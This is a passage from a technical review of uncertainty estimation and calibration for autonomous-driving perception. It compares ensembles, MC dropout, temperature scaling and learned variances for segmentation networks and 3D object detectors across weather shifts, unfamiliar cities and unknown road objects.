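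The variance is the same for the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 1, which solves the problem with shifts. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* adopts this formula and describes it as avoiding the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. But networks whose predictions are split equally between 0 and 1 still have three times the variance of networks whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the objection about complete ignorance remains.

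In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all outcomes are equally likely, while a single distribution cannot. For example, a credal set might give the probability of a pedestrian only as a range from 0.1 to 0.8, and a cautious planner could prepare for 0.8. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, such methods detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did. They developed some of these methods themselves, and the comparison did not include driving data.

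### When several outcomes are possible

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied language models that answer factual questions. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the predicted one. For questions with several correct answers, they estimated the true distribution from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They checked how often an uncertainty score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance.

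Across three language models, mutual information scored 0.85 to 0.87 on questions with one correct answer, but 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.58 to 0.60 on two sets of ambiguous questions. The other methods, including ones based on entropy or on the models' internal states, also did much worse on ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in language models when uncertainty had sources other than missing knowledge.

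Tomov and colleagues explain the result with a proof that applies to any classifier. If only one answer is correct, a good prediction must put nearly all its probability on that answer. Networks that disagree strongly cannot average to such a prediction, so high mutual information implies a large error. This reasoning fails if several outcomes are possible.

For example, suppose three networks predict what the car ahead will do at a junction. The first gives a probability of 1 to turning left, the second to going straight, and the third to turning right. Their mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. But if drivers there choose each option a third of the time, the averaged forecast is exactly right. If instead each network gives every option a probability of one third, but all drivers go straight, the mutual information is zero and the forecast is badly wrong.

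Tomov and colleagues' definition counts only the error of the average, which is what matters to a planner that acts on that average. It does not capture the possibility that the first three networks may lack knowledge and have got the average right by luck. Their tests did not include road users, whose next move is often uncertain in the same way.

### Tests on street scenes

The results from Mucsányi, Wimmer and Tomov all come from outside driving. *ValUES* contains a more direct test, which trained segmentation networks on street scenes from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V. To create noise, it randomly changed the labels of five classes, such as "car" and "person", to a second version of the class a third of the time. To create epistemic uncertainty, it tested the networks on real streets from Cityscapes. The methods included MC dropout and an ensemble of five networks.

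| Measure | Captured the label noise? | Distinguished real streets from the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Partially | Mostly not |
| Epistemic | No | Yes |

This is close to what the theory predicts. The separation was less clear on lung scans, where the noise was real disagreement between four radiologists and epistemic measures often captured it too.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) call the label changes a poor simulation of noise because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce them perfectly. Noise from rain or a half-hidden cyclist varies with the image and is harder to learn. Moving from game images to real photographs is also a larger change than moving from one city to the next.

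When Christensen and colleagues tested models on three sets of medical images, ensembles separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty best. But in every model that sampled several networks, the epistemic estimate was on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, because the networks mostly agreed. If a planner received only the total, a change in the epistemic part would barely affect its input. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help.

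*Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* (2022) also used Cityscapes to test whether more training data reduces uncertainty. Average predictive entropy stayed between 0.814 and 0.823 for training sets of different sizes, and prediction quality barely changed. This suggests that most of the uncertainty on familiar streets was aleatoric, but it does not show what would happen in a new city.

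### Useful scores that mix both kinds

An uncertainty score that mixes noise and ignorance can still identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, because both cause errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), mutual information alone predicted language models' errors very poorly on ambiguous questions, but a combination of all the uncertainty scores predicted errors best. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods could still distinguish right predictions from wrong ones on ImageNet when heavy corruption reduced accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 this ability declined along with accuracy.

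These results support using uncertainty scores, but they only weakly justify the extra computation an ensemble needs. On ordinary ImageNet images, most methods' AUROC for detecting errors was within 0.014 of a single conventional network's.

Choosing training data is a better test of the epistemic part, because more examples cannot remove noise. On the street scenes in *ValUES*, images chosen by epistemic uncertainty improved the networks more than images chosen by total uncertainty, but only marginally more than images chosen at random.

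*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) describes a way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by repeatedly collecting more data where uncertainty is high and retraining the networks. Uncertainty that disappears was epistemic, and the rest is treated as aleatoric. A fleet operator could do this between software releases, but a car could not do it while deciding whether to brake.

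### Errors that all the networks share

Sampled networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three networks, trained only on flat roads, estimate the distance to the car ahead from a single camera. They have learned that the higher a car's wheels appear in the image, the farther away it is. On a rising road, the wheels appear higher than they would on a flat one. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a rise of less than 40 centimetres makes a car 30 metres away appear to be 40 metres away.

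If the networks estimate 39, 40 and 41 metres, their disagreement is small. The expected squared error has a third part, which depends on the true distance $\mu^*$:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m[\mu_m]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

With a noise variance of 1 m², the networks predict a total variance of 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 m², or a standard deviation of 1.3 metres. The expected squared error is 101.67 m². The 100 m² difference is epistemic by definition, because training on hilly roads could remove it, but no measure of disagreement between the networks can detect it. Reweighting the training examples as Jain and Bates do would not help, because every reweighted dataset would still contain only flat roads.

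Mucsányi and colleagues call this third part bias. They could estimate it on ImageNet because annotators' votes provided a reference. On ordinary images, most methods' uncertainty scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the bias, so the scores were often high where the networks shared an error. As corruption increased, the correlation weakened on ImageNet but strengthened on CIFAR-10.

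A car has no annotators' votes to use, but it may have a second sensor whose errors have different causes. Lidar measures distance from the travel time of light, which doesn't depend on the slope of the road, so a reading of 30 metres would contradict all three networks.

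## Are segmentation networks well calibrated on unfamiliar streets?

When no second sensor contradicts a wrong prediction, a vehicle has to rely on the network's own confidence. Many tests of that confidence use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel of a camera image. In these tests, networks are not well calibrated on unfamiliar streets, and they tend to become more overconfident the more the images differ from their training data. Ensembles and temperature scaling reduce this overconfidence but do not remove it. Better calibration also does not solve the separate problem of objects from unknown classes.

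The studies draw on a handful of datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 2,975 for training, 500 for validation | Real streets in clear weather |
| Synscapes | 25,000 | Computer-generated streets with the same classes as Cityscapes |
| ACDC | 4,006 | Real streets in fog, rain and snow and at night |
| MUAD | 3,420 for training, 551 familiar and 1,668 unfamiliar for testing | Computer-generated streets, some with unknown objects |
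| A2D2 | 12,264 for training | Real highways and urban roads, plus a test set of scenes that fit neither group |

Most of these studies measure accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that the network, the annotator or both assign to it. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67. The mean over classes is the mIoU. Some studies instead use the Dice score, which divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas. The same pedestrian then scores 160 / 200 = 0.80, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

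### Early tests of dropout and ensembles

The 2018 comparison by Mukhoti and Gal used DeepLab-v3+, one of the most accurate segmentation networks of its time. Dropout after every convolution made training too slow, so they put only four dropout layers in the middle of the network, each with a rate of 0.5. A second version used concrete dropout, which learns the rates. They trained and tested both versions on Cityscapes.

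The mIoU was 78.1 with MC dropout and 79.1 with concrete dropout, compared with a published figure of 79.1 for the ordinary network. Both kinds of dropout improved the uncertainty estimates. Of the image patches each network marked as certain, 4.7% were inaccurate for the ordinary network, 1.3% for MC dropout and 0.9% for concrete dropout. In two examples where a network mistook a truck for a bus, the entropy was high on the mislabelled pixels.

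After temperature scaling, the three networks had almost the same calibration error, but they needed different amounts of correction. The best temperature was 4.7 for the ordinary network, 3.1 for MC dropout and 3.2 for concrete dropout. All three were therefore overconfident before scaling, with the ordinary network the most overconfident, even though the test images came from the same dataset as the training images and the experiment included no unfamiliar streets.

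Gustafsson and colleagues added that test a year later. They trained DeepLabv3 networks on 2,975 Synscapes images, the same number as in the Cityscapes training set, and tested them on the 500 real images in the Cityscapes validation set. They used ensembles of 1 to 16 networks, and dropout networks that made 1 to 16 passes, with dropout after the last four blocks of the backbone. To measure how much the results varied by chance, they drew eight random ensembles of each size from a pool of 26 trained networks and repeated the dropout experiment with eight networks.

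Ensembles and dropout both became better calibrated and better at ranking errors with more samples, but ensembles improved faster. A single network was clearly overconfident on the real streets. As the ensemble grew, its calibration error fell steeply and then levelled off, leaving it slightly underconfident. Dropout stopped improving while still somewhat overconfident.

Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that ensembles should replace dropout as the standard method. But they acknowledged that dropout has many more design choices, such as the dropout rate and where to place the layers, and that careful tuning might close the gap with ensembles on a particular task. The experiment also did not show whether a temperature fitted on synthetic images would have helped a single network as much as adding 15 networks did.

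### When averaging makes calibration worse

More recent results on MUAD seem to contradict the case for ensembles. Lafage and colleagues trained U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network. They compared an ordinary U-Net, a U-Net with ten dropout passes, and several kinds of four-member ensemble, and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Method | mIoU (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | NLL (lower is better) |
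|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6 | 0.51% | 0.18 |
| MC dropout | 68.8 | 1.52% | 0.21 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9 | 2.73% | 0.24 |
| Packed ensemble | 71.9 | 1.91% | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9 | 1.58% | 0.17 |

The deep ensemble was by far the most accurate, six points of mIoU ahead of MC dropout, but its calibration error was slightly higher than dropout's and three times the single network's. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, random changes to training images that make a network more robust. They report one calibration score per method, with no separate score for the unfamiliar images.

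The arithmetic of averaging explains how an ensemble can be both more accurate and less well calibrated than its members. The confidence of an ensemble is the largest value in its averaged prediction, and this can never exceed the average of the members' own confidences:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence wherever its members disagree, and it usually raises accuracy. For example, if one network gives "car" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the members' average confidence is 0.8, but the averaged prediction for "car" is 0.6. This brings confidence and accuracy closer together if the members were overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident if they were already well calibrated.

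The MUAD figures fit this explanation. The single network labelled 93.6% of pixels correctly and had an ECE of 0.51%, so its average confidence was at most 94.1%. If the ensemble's members resembled it, the ensemble's average confidence was also at most 94.1%, slightly below its accuracy of 94.3%. In the experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues on real streets, the single networks were clearly overconfident, so averaging improved calibration until the ensemble became slightly underconfident.

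Underconfidence of one or two percentage points is much less dangerous than overconfidence of the same size, but ECE penalises them equally. The deep ensemble had the best NLL, a proper score that also rewards accuracy. Among the 80% of pixels with the highest confidence, the ensemble mislabelled 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for the single network and 1.7% for MC dropout. Part of that advantage comes from the ensemble making fewer errors overall.

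### Noise, blur and artificial fog

Kirscher and colleagues found that their single networks were poorly calibrated even on clean Cityscapes images, which left more miscalibration for an ensemble to correct. They tested an ensemble of five networks on 400 of the validation images. To make the corrupted versions, they applied one change to each image: noise, blur, extra brightness, heavy compression or fog.

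They also compared averaging the networks' probabilities with averaging their raw class scores before softmax. Suppose two networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 in a two-class problem. The average probability is 0.745. The raw score for "pedestrian" is 4.6 higher than the other class's score in the first network and equal to it in the second, so the average difference is 2.3, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.91. Averaging scores therefore lets a very confident network outweigh an uncertain one.

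| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, mild corruption | ECE, strong corruption | Dice, clean | Dice, strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 71.7 | 58.3 |
| Ensemble, average of scores | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 79.4 | 70.2 |
| Ensemble, average of probabilities | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 78.1 | 68.2 |

Kirscher and colleagues conclude that ensembles improve segmentation but do not reliably fix calibration. Under strong corruption, averaging probabilities removed over 40% of the single network's calibration error, but the remaining error was larger than a single network's on clean images. Averaging scores gave better segmentation but removed only about a fifth of the calibration error. After temperature scaling, the better-calibrated ensemble still had a calibration error of 0.062.

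Calibration errors were larger near the edges of objects. Under strong corruption, the probability-averaged ensemble had an ECE of 0.190 when pixels near boundaries were given more weight, more than twice its unweighted ECE. Temperature scaling reduced the weighted ECE to 0.109. A planner needs to know where the edge of a parked car or kerb is to decide how closely the vehicle can pass, so an average dominated by pixels in the middle of the road understates the problem.

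More flexible corrections can do harm. One method fits a separate correction for each predicted class, setting 8,400 adjustable numbers from only 50 clean images. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class. Under strong corruption it did so for 11% of pixels and cut the ensemble's Dice score from 68.2 to 57.7, and its calibration error of 0.076 was still higher than with a single temperature. When Kirscher and colleagues constrained similar corrections so they could not change the predicted class, the Dice score stayed at 68.2 and the calibration error fell to between 0.065 and 0.070.

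These corruptions change the image of a street but not its layout. A blurred photograph of a German street still shows German kerbs, signs and vans, so the results apply more to degraded images than to unfamiliar places.

### Unfamiliar kinds of road

Pavlitska and colleagues tested unfamiliar scenes more directly, evaluating mixtures of a highway expert and an urban expert on 1,421 A2D2 images of scenes absent from both training sets. The mixtures were better calibrated than the comparison ensemble and MC dropout on every measure except the largest error in any single confidence bin.

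The ensemble in this comparison averaged the same two experts with equal weights, so on a highway the urban expert had as much influence as the highway expert. The result shows that sensible weights are better than equal ones when the members have trained on different data. The comparison did not test whether a mixture would beat a deep ensemble, whose networks have all trained on all the data.

A second experiment, on Cityscapes, was closer to that comparison because its experts did not specialise. An ensemble of five networks had an ECE of 0.017 and an mIoU of 0.640, compared with 0.018 and 0.641 for MC dropout with two passes, and 0.020 and 0.627 for mixtures of five experts. The differences in calibration are tiny, and going from two to ten networks did not lower the ensemble's ECE. Unlike in the MUAD results, the ensemble was also no more accurate than dropout. On corrupted A2D2 images,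 the ensemble often had a lower ECE and Brier score than the mixture.

On the corrupted images, at the best threshold, entropy from two dropout passes marked 99% of the inaccurate patches as uncertain, while mutual information from the same passes marked only 14%. Mutual information from the ensemble marked 77%. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the two passes probably produce predictions too similar for mutual information to flag most errors. A designer who switches from total uncertainty (entropy) to epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) with a sampling method that takes little compute may therefore lose most of the warnings.

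### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Artificial fog is a rough substitute for real weather, which also brings wet reflections, headlight glare and snow on the kerb. *DA-Cal* tested networks on ACDC after training them on labelled Cityscapes images. Most had also adapted to bad weather by self-training on unlabelled images of the new conditions. A slowly updated copy of the network, called the teacher, labels those images, and the network trains on those labels.

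Self-training can make poor calibration worse, because the network learns from its own mistakes as if they were facts. The method in *DA-Cal* adds a small network that looks at the image and the class scores and chooses a temperature for each pixel. No labels exist for the bad-weather images, so the temperatures have to prove themselves indirectly. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the segmentation network and train it for one step on the teacher's probabilities, softened or sharpened by the current temperatures.
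2. Test the copy on images that combine pieces of clear and bad-weather scenes, and adjust the temperature network so that the copy would have done better.
3. Update the real segmentation network with the teacher's labels and the newly calibrated probabilities.

The results below are for MIC, one of the stronger self-training methods. The ECE here weights each class equally, so the values are higher than those in other studies and cannot be compared with them.

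| Network | ECE on ACDC |
|---|---|
| Trained only on clear images | 0.258 |
| Adapted with unlabelled bad-weather images | 0.189 |
| Adapted, with a temperature fitted on clear images | 0.157 |
| Adapted, as an ensemble | 0.146 |
| Adapted, with a learned temperature for each pixel | 0.106 |
| Trained on labelled bad-weather images | 0.088 |

The last row shows how much error remains when the weather is familiar. The ensemble removed 43% of the adapted network's error above that level, and the learned temperatures removed 83%. An ensemble was better than a single temperature here, but *DA-Cal* did not test the two together, a combination that worked best in the experiments by Kirscher and colleagues.

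The paper tests MC dropout only in a separate experiment, on networks trained on images from Grand Theft Auto V and adapted to Cityscapes. MC dropout reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.071, while the ensemble reduced it to 0.065. The learned temperatures reduced it to 0.046, lower than the 0.059 of a network trained on labelled Cityscapes images. They also raised the mIoU from 75.5 to 76.3. One version of the method builds the correction into the network, so it adds no computation in the car.

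The main limitation of adaptation is that it needs images of the new conditions in advance. A fleet operator could record snowy streets over a winter and retrain without paying for labels. But a car in its fleet's first snowfall would be in the situation shown in the table's first row, where the calibration error is almost three times that of a network trained for the weather.

### Objects the network has no class for

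A segmentation network with 19 classes must assign every pixel of a wardrobe lying on the road to one of those classes, such as road, car or building. Detecting such objects requires an additional score for each pixel that is high on the wardrobe and low elsewhere. The public benchmarks Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test this for road scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan measures results by object as well as by pixel, which matters because a detector that finds every pixel of a sofa (9,900 pixels) and none of a brick (100 pixels) has found 99% of the unknown pixels but only half of the objects.

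Lafage and colleagues tested the detection of unknown objects on MUAD with the same networks as before:

| Method | AUROC | Familiar pixels flagged when 95% of unknown pixels are |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.813 | 57% |
| MC dropout | 0.832 | 49% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.834 | 48% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.840 | 51% |

Every method in this table that makes several predictions did slightly better than the single network, but none is close to usable at this threshold. In an image with a million familiar pixels, the deep ensemble would flag about half a million of them. Averaged over all thresholds, only about 22% of the pixels it flagged belonged to unknown objects, the best precision of any method in the test.

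A score from a single pass can do better than an ensemble. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, combine two signals that softmax discards or never receives. The first, called the energy score, depends on how high the raw class scores $f_k$ are:

$$E = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k / T}$$

With $T = 1$ and two classes, raw scores of 10 and 5 give an energy of 10.0, while scores of 2 and −3 give 2.0. Softmax returns 0.993 for the top class in both cases, but the energy score shows that the second object did not strongly resemble either class.

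The second signal compares the pixel's internal features $h$ with those of familiar pixels. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. If $\mu$ is their average and $P$ projects onto those directions, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert P(h - \mu)\rVert}{\lVert h - \mu \rVert}$$

is close to 1 for a pixel that varies in the usual ways. A pixel that lies 3 units from the average along the usual directions and 4 units away from them has a ratio of 3 / 5 = 0.6. The detector puts both signals on a common scale using familiar images only, then adds them with weights of 0.6 for the ratio and 0.4 for the energy. A low total means that the pixel is probably unfamiliar.

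On a small subset of MUAD, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the ratio alone, 0.817 for the energy alone, and 0.812 for the entropy of an ensemble's predictions. In three example scenes, the combined score covered the unknown objects more completely than the ensemble's entropy, which was also high along the edges of ordinary objects. But the ensemble was better at thresholds set to catch nearly every unknown pixel, which a safety engineer might choose.

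Zhang and colleagues tested the score on only one small synthetic dataset, not on Fishyscapes or SegmentMeIfYouCan. They used the ensemble's entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, rather than its mutual information. This may explain some of the false alarms at edges, where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

### Why weather and new objects give different results

The correct label for a car in fog is still one of the classes the networks can predict. If five networks give "car" an average probability of 0.7 and such predictions are right 70% of the time, the ensemble is well calibrated. Fog mostly makes the networks overconfident, so lowering their confidence, either by averaging their predictions or by temperature scaling, tends to improve calibration.

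No amount of scaling can calibrate a 19-class segmentation network on an object outside its classes, such as a wardrobe on the road. Every label is wrong, so the correct confidence is zero for each class. But softmax outputs must sum to one, so the top class always gets at least 1/19, or about 5%. Only the relative score matters: the wardrobe should receive a higher uncertainty score than the road around it. An ensemble helps if its members disagree about the wardrobe, but they may not, because they all learned to separate the same 19 classes.

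Better calibration therefore does not always mean better detection. BatchEnsemble had the worst segmentation and calibration of all the methods on MUAD, yet it raised the fewest false alarms when detecting 95% of unknown pixels. Lafage and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of an ensemble of three image classifiers trained on ImageNet from 0.03 to 0.01, but also lowered its AUROC for detecting very different images from 0.921 to 0.912.

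The two kinds of shift also differ in how much of the image they affect. Fog changes almost every pixel, so one correction for the whole image can remove much of the error. A wardrobe covers a small area, so it barely affects a correction fitted to the average pixel. Zhang and colleagues warn that unknown objects and environmental changes may affect uncertainty differently, and they chose their subset of MUAD partly to exclude severe weather and lighting from the comparison.

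Fog and an unknown object can occur together on a real road. Suppose a detector flags pixels with an entropy above 0.5 bits, a threshold that engineers chose on clear days. If fog raises the entropy of ordinary road from 0.1 to 0.6 bits, the detector flags the whole street, and a wardrobe at 0.8 bits no longer stands out. Comparing each pixel with the typical entropy of its own image would correct for evenly spread fog, but the detector would then miss an unknown object that fills most of the view, such as the side of an overturned trailer.

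## Are 3D object detectors and occupancy networks well calibrated?

A segmentation network can label the pixels of a wardrobe on the road, but a planner also needs the wardrobe's position and size in metres. A 3D object detector supplies these as a box with a centre, length, width, height and heading angle, and gives the box a confidence score for each class. A probabilistic detector also predicts a variance for each of the box's parameters, so its calibration depends on these variances as well as the class scores.

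3D object detectors and occupancy networks can both be fairly well calibrated on familiar streets if the detector has a learned variance output and a separate correction for each class. Their calibration gets worse with corrupted sensor data and in new cities. MC dropout and ensembles did badly in the most detailed comparison, but that comparison seems to have left out the noise part of their uncertainty.

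### Matching boxes from different passes

In segmentation, pixel 500 is the same pixel in every pass, so averaging its predictions is easy. A detector outputs a list of boxes, and the lists from two passes can differ in length and order. One has to match the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them or measuring their spread.

*LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) groups boxes that appear to show the same object and keeps a group only if more than half of the passes contributed to it. With four passes, a group needs at least three boxes. It then averages the boxes in each group, except for the heading, which it takes from the most confident box. If two passes gave a car headings of 0° and 180°, the average of 90° would place the car across the lane.

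Crowded scenes make grouping harder. Suppose two traffic cones stand 80 centimetres apart and a program groups all boxes that lie within a metre of each other. Six passes produce twelve boxes, which form a single group, and their average lies in the gap between the cones. A smaller limit would separate the cones but would also split more objects whose boxes disagree. Even the one-metre limit can do this. If six passes place a distant lorry at points two metres apart, the program finds six separate objects, and a rule that discards single boxes deletes the lorry. Grouping can therefore remove the largest disagreements, which matter most for estimating uncertainty.

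### Early results with lidar

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer, 2018) avoided the problem of matching boxes across samples by sampling only the last part of a vehicle detector. The early layers proposed regions that might contain a vehicle, and three later layers with dropout then processed each region 40 times. The 40 boxes for a region therefore needed no matching. But if the early layers missed a vehicle, it received no box and no uncertainty estimate.

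They trained the detector on 9,918 lidar scans from KITTI, a dataset recorded on German roads, and tested it on 2,010 others. An extra output estimated the noise in each box coordinate. The two kinds of uncertainty responded to different things:

| | Epistemic (spread over 40 passes) | Aleatoric (learned noise output) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of the box | Higher for inaccurate boxes | Little relation |
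| Typical high values | Vans, trucks, false detections, oddly shaped boxes | Distant vehicles, hidden corners |

This fits the theory well, since the training data contained few large vehicles and a distant car reflects few laser pulses. Learning the noise also improved detection slightly, raising the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.634 to 0.651 at a required overlap of 0.5. Dropout sampling alone lowered the score from 0.634 to 0.625.

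Feng and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results show when the uncertainty was high but not whether it matched the detector's actual errors. The detector processed only 0.3 scans per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 46 metres while it processed one scan.

### Sampling against a learned variance

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration on nuScenes, which contains crowded city scenes from Boston and Singapore with ten object classes. They tested a camera detector and a lidar detector, each of which outputs 900 candidate boxes per scene. They ran MC dropout with six passes and built the ensemble from six networks. They then grouped boxes of the same class with the DBSCAN clustering algorithm and discarded any box left on its own.

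Each detector also had a variance head, an extra output trained to predict the squared error of each box coordinate. To calibrate it, Beemelmanns and colleagues set aside 40% of the validation scenes and fitted one scaling factor per coordinate and class. The table gives the miscalibration area as a percentage (zero is perfect) and the mean average precision (mAP), which measures detection accuracy.

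| Source of the box variance | Camera: centre | Camera: size | Camera: mAP | Lidar: centre | Lidar: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 35.9 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble | 28.9 | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.1 | 50.8 |
| Spread across the detector's six layers | 31.8 | 39.7 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 53.7 |
| Variance head | 4.4 | 4.6 | 38.3 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
| Linear function of distance, per class | 2.4 | 2.4 | 38.3 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
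| Variance head, scaled per class | 1.7 | 2.1 | 38.3 | 1.5 | 54.5 |

These areas are easier to interpret as errors in the standard deviation. If the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is $r$ times the true one, with $r$ below 1, then

$$\text{MCA} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r$$

An area of 35.9% corresponds to $r = 0.23$, so the stated standard deviations would be less than a quarter of the correct size. For the ensemble, $r$ is about 0.34, and for the uncalibrated variance head it is 0.87. A real detector's errors are less uniform than this calculation assumes, but the paper confirms that the sampled methods were mainly overconfident.

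The ensembles also lowered accuracy, which is unusual. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the clustering, which merged neighbouring cones and barriers. Changing the distance measure and the grouping limit did not solve the problem. With one distance measure, doubling the ensemble to twelve networks reduced the camera detector's mAP from 27.5 to 23.5.

### Was the comparison fair?

Beemelmanns and colleagues say they compute the sampled methods' variances from the boxes in each cluster, and they do not mention adding the noise variance. If they used only the spread of those boxes, the sampled methods would be overconfident even with perfect networks.

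If the noise variance of a box centre is 1 m² and the networks' means have a variance of 0.2 m², the true total variance is 1.2 m², but a method that reports only the spread of the means gives 0.2 m². Then $r = \sqrt{0.2/1.2} = 0.41$ and the miscalibration area is 25%, close to the ensemble's results of 28.9% and 23.1%. The other rows of the table are consistent with this explanation. All three methods that measure only a spread have areas above 20%, including one that uses neither dropout nor an ensemble, while every method fitted to the actual errors has an area below 5%.

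Clustering probably reduced the spread further by separating boxes that disagreed strongly. When Beemelmanns and colleagues loosened the clustering limit for the camera ensemble, its miscalibration area fell from 29.3% to 23.6%.

Older results on KITTI also suggest that the missing noise term matters. Pitropov and colleagues gave every network in their ensemble a noise output, and did the same for MC dropout. The calibration error of the boxes, on a measure similar to the miscalibration area, was then between 0.05 and 0.07 for all sampled methods. In one example scene, the spread between passes was small and the noise variance grew strongly with distance, so leaving out the noise would have removed most of the total variance. Merging did not harm accuracy on KITTI. An ensemble of four raised the mAP of the PointPillars detector from 62.4 to 67.2, although its members individually scored about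 62 to 63. KITTI has three classes and less crowded scenes, which makes grouping easier.

Pitropov and colleagues did not measure the calibration of a single network with a noise output, so their results show that sampled boxes can be reasonably well calibrated, but not that sampling improves calibration. Sampling is also slower. Four dropout passes take 100 milliseconds per scan and four networks take 112, compared with 36 for the ordinary detector.

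The paper's own method took 45 milliseconds. It trains one network on pairs of scans, with a separate output head to detect the objects in each scan. In use, both heads receive the same scan, so one pass gives two predictions. The mAP was 64.6, between those of the single detector and the ensemble. The network did not have enough capacity for a third head.

The missing noise term cannot explain the results for class confidence, which does not depend on box variances. On nuScenes, the camera detector had a D-ECE of 8.6%, compared with 9.5% for MC dropout and 9.1% for the ensemble. Sampling did not improve calibration here, although clustering errors also affect D-ECE. Correcting the single detector's confidences separately for each class lowered its D-ECE to 3.0%. Beemelmanns and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, did not report the same correction for the ensemble.

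A low miscalibration area is also weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. For the camera detector, a variance that depended only on an object's class and distance had an area of 2.4%, which was better than the uncalibrated variance head. Yet this variance would be the same for a rickshaw as for a car at the same distance if the detector classified both as cars. The measure also covers only boxes whose centres are at most two metres from those of the real objects they match, so it leaves out false detections, missed objects and the largest position errors.

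### Adjusting the correction to familiarity

A correction fitted on clear days applies the same scaling in a snowstorm. Beemelmanns and colleagues make it depend on feature density. For each candidate box, they take the 256 numbers from which the detector computes its output, and a separate model estimates how common such numbers are among correctly detected training objects. If $z$ is the density in standard deviations above or below its average, the corrected variance is

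$$\sigma'^2 = \hat\sigma^2\,\big[1 + \gamma \tanh(s z)\big]$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the ordinary calibrated variance. The strength $s$ comes from the calibration scenes, and $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.3$, $s = -0.5$ and an unusual object at $z = -3$, a variance of 1 m² becomes 1.27 m². The standard deviation rises from 1 metre to only 1.13 metres, and no object, however strange, can get more than 1.14 metres. This cap prevents wild corrections, but it also means that the method cannot produce a suitable variance for an object whose position is wrong by several metres.

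Isotonic regression was the best correction for the camera detector's class confidence. It fits a step function from the stated confidence to the observed precision. The density-aware version applies this function to a weighted sum of confidence and density. The tests used artificial snow, fog, motion blur and brightness changes, as well as missing laser beams and points for the lidar detector.

| Class confidence (D-ECE) | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
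|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, with feature density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary per-class correction. Density adds little, and calibration on corrupted data remains far worse than on clean data. Density sometimes had a larger effect on box variances. For lidar in artificial snow, it reduced the miscalibration area of the box centres from 4.5% to 2.2%, but for spatially misaligned lidar data, it increased the area from 7.6% to 8.9%.

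Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, which is a more direct test of unfamiliar streets. Isotonic regression lowered the D-ECE from 10.1% to 5.1%, and density lowered it to 3.6%. For the box centres, scaling reduced the miscalibration area from 10.1% to 8.6%, and density reduced it only to 8.4%. When the training data included both cities, scaling had reduced it to 1.7%. The Boston detector also had less training data, so the new city may not explain the whole difference.

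The corruption and Singapore tests left out both MC dropout and the ensemble, so the comparison covers these two methods only on familiar data, where epistemic uncertainty should matter least.

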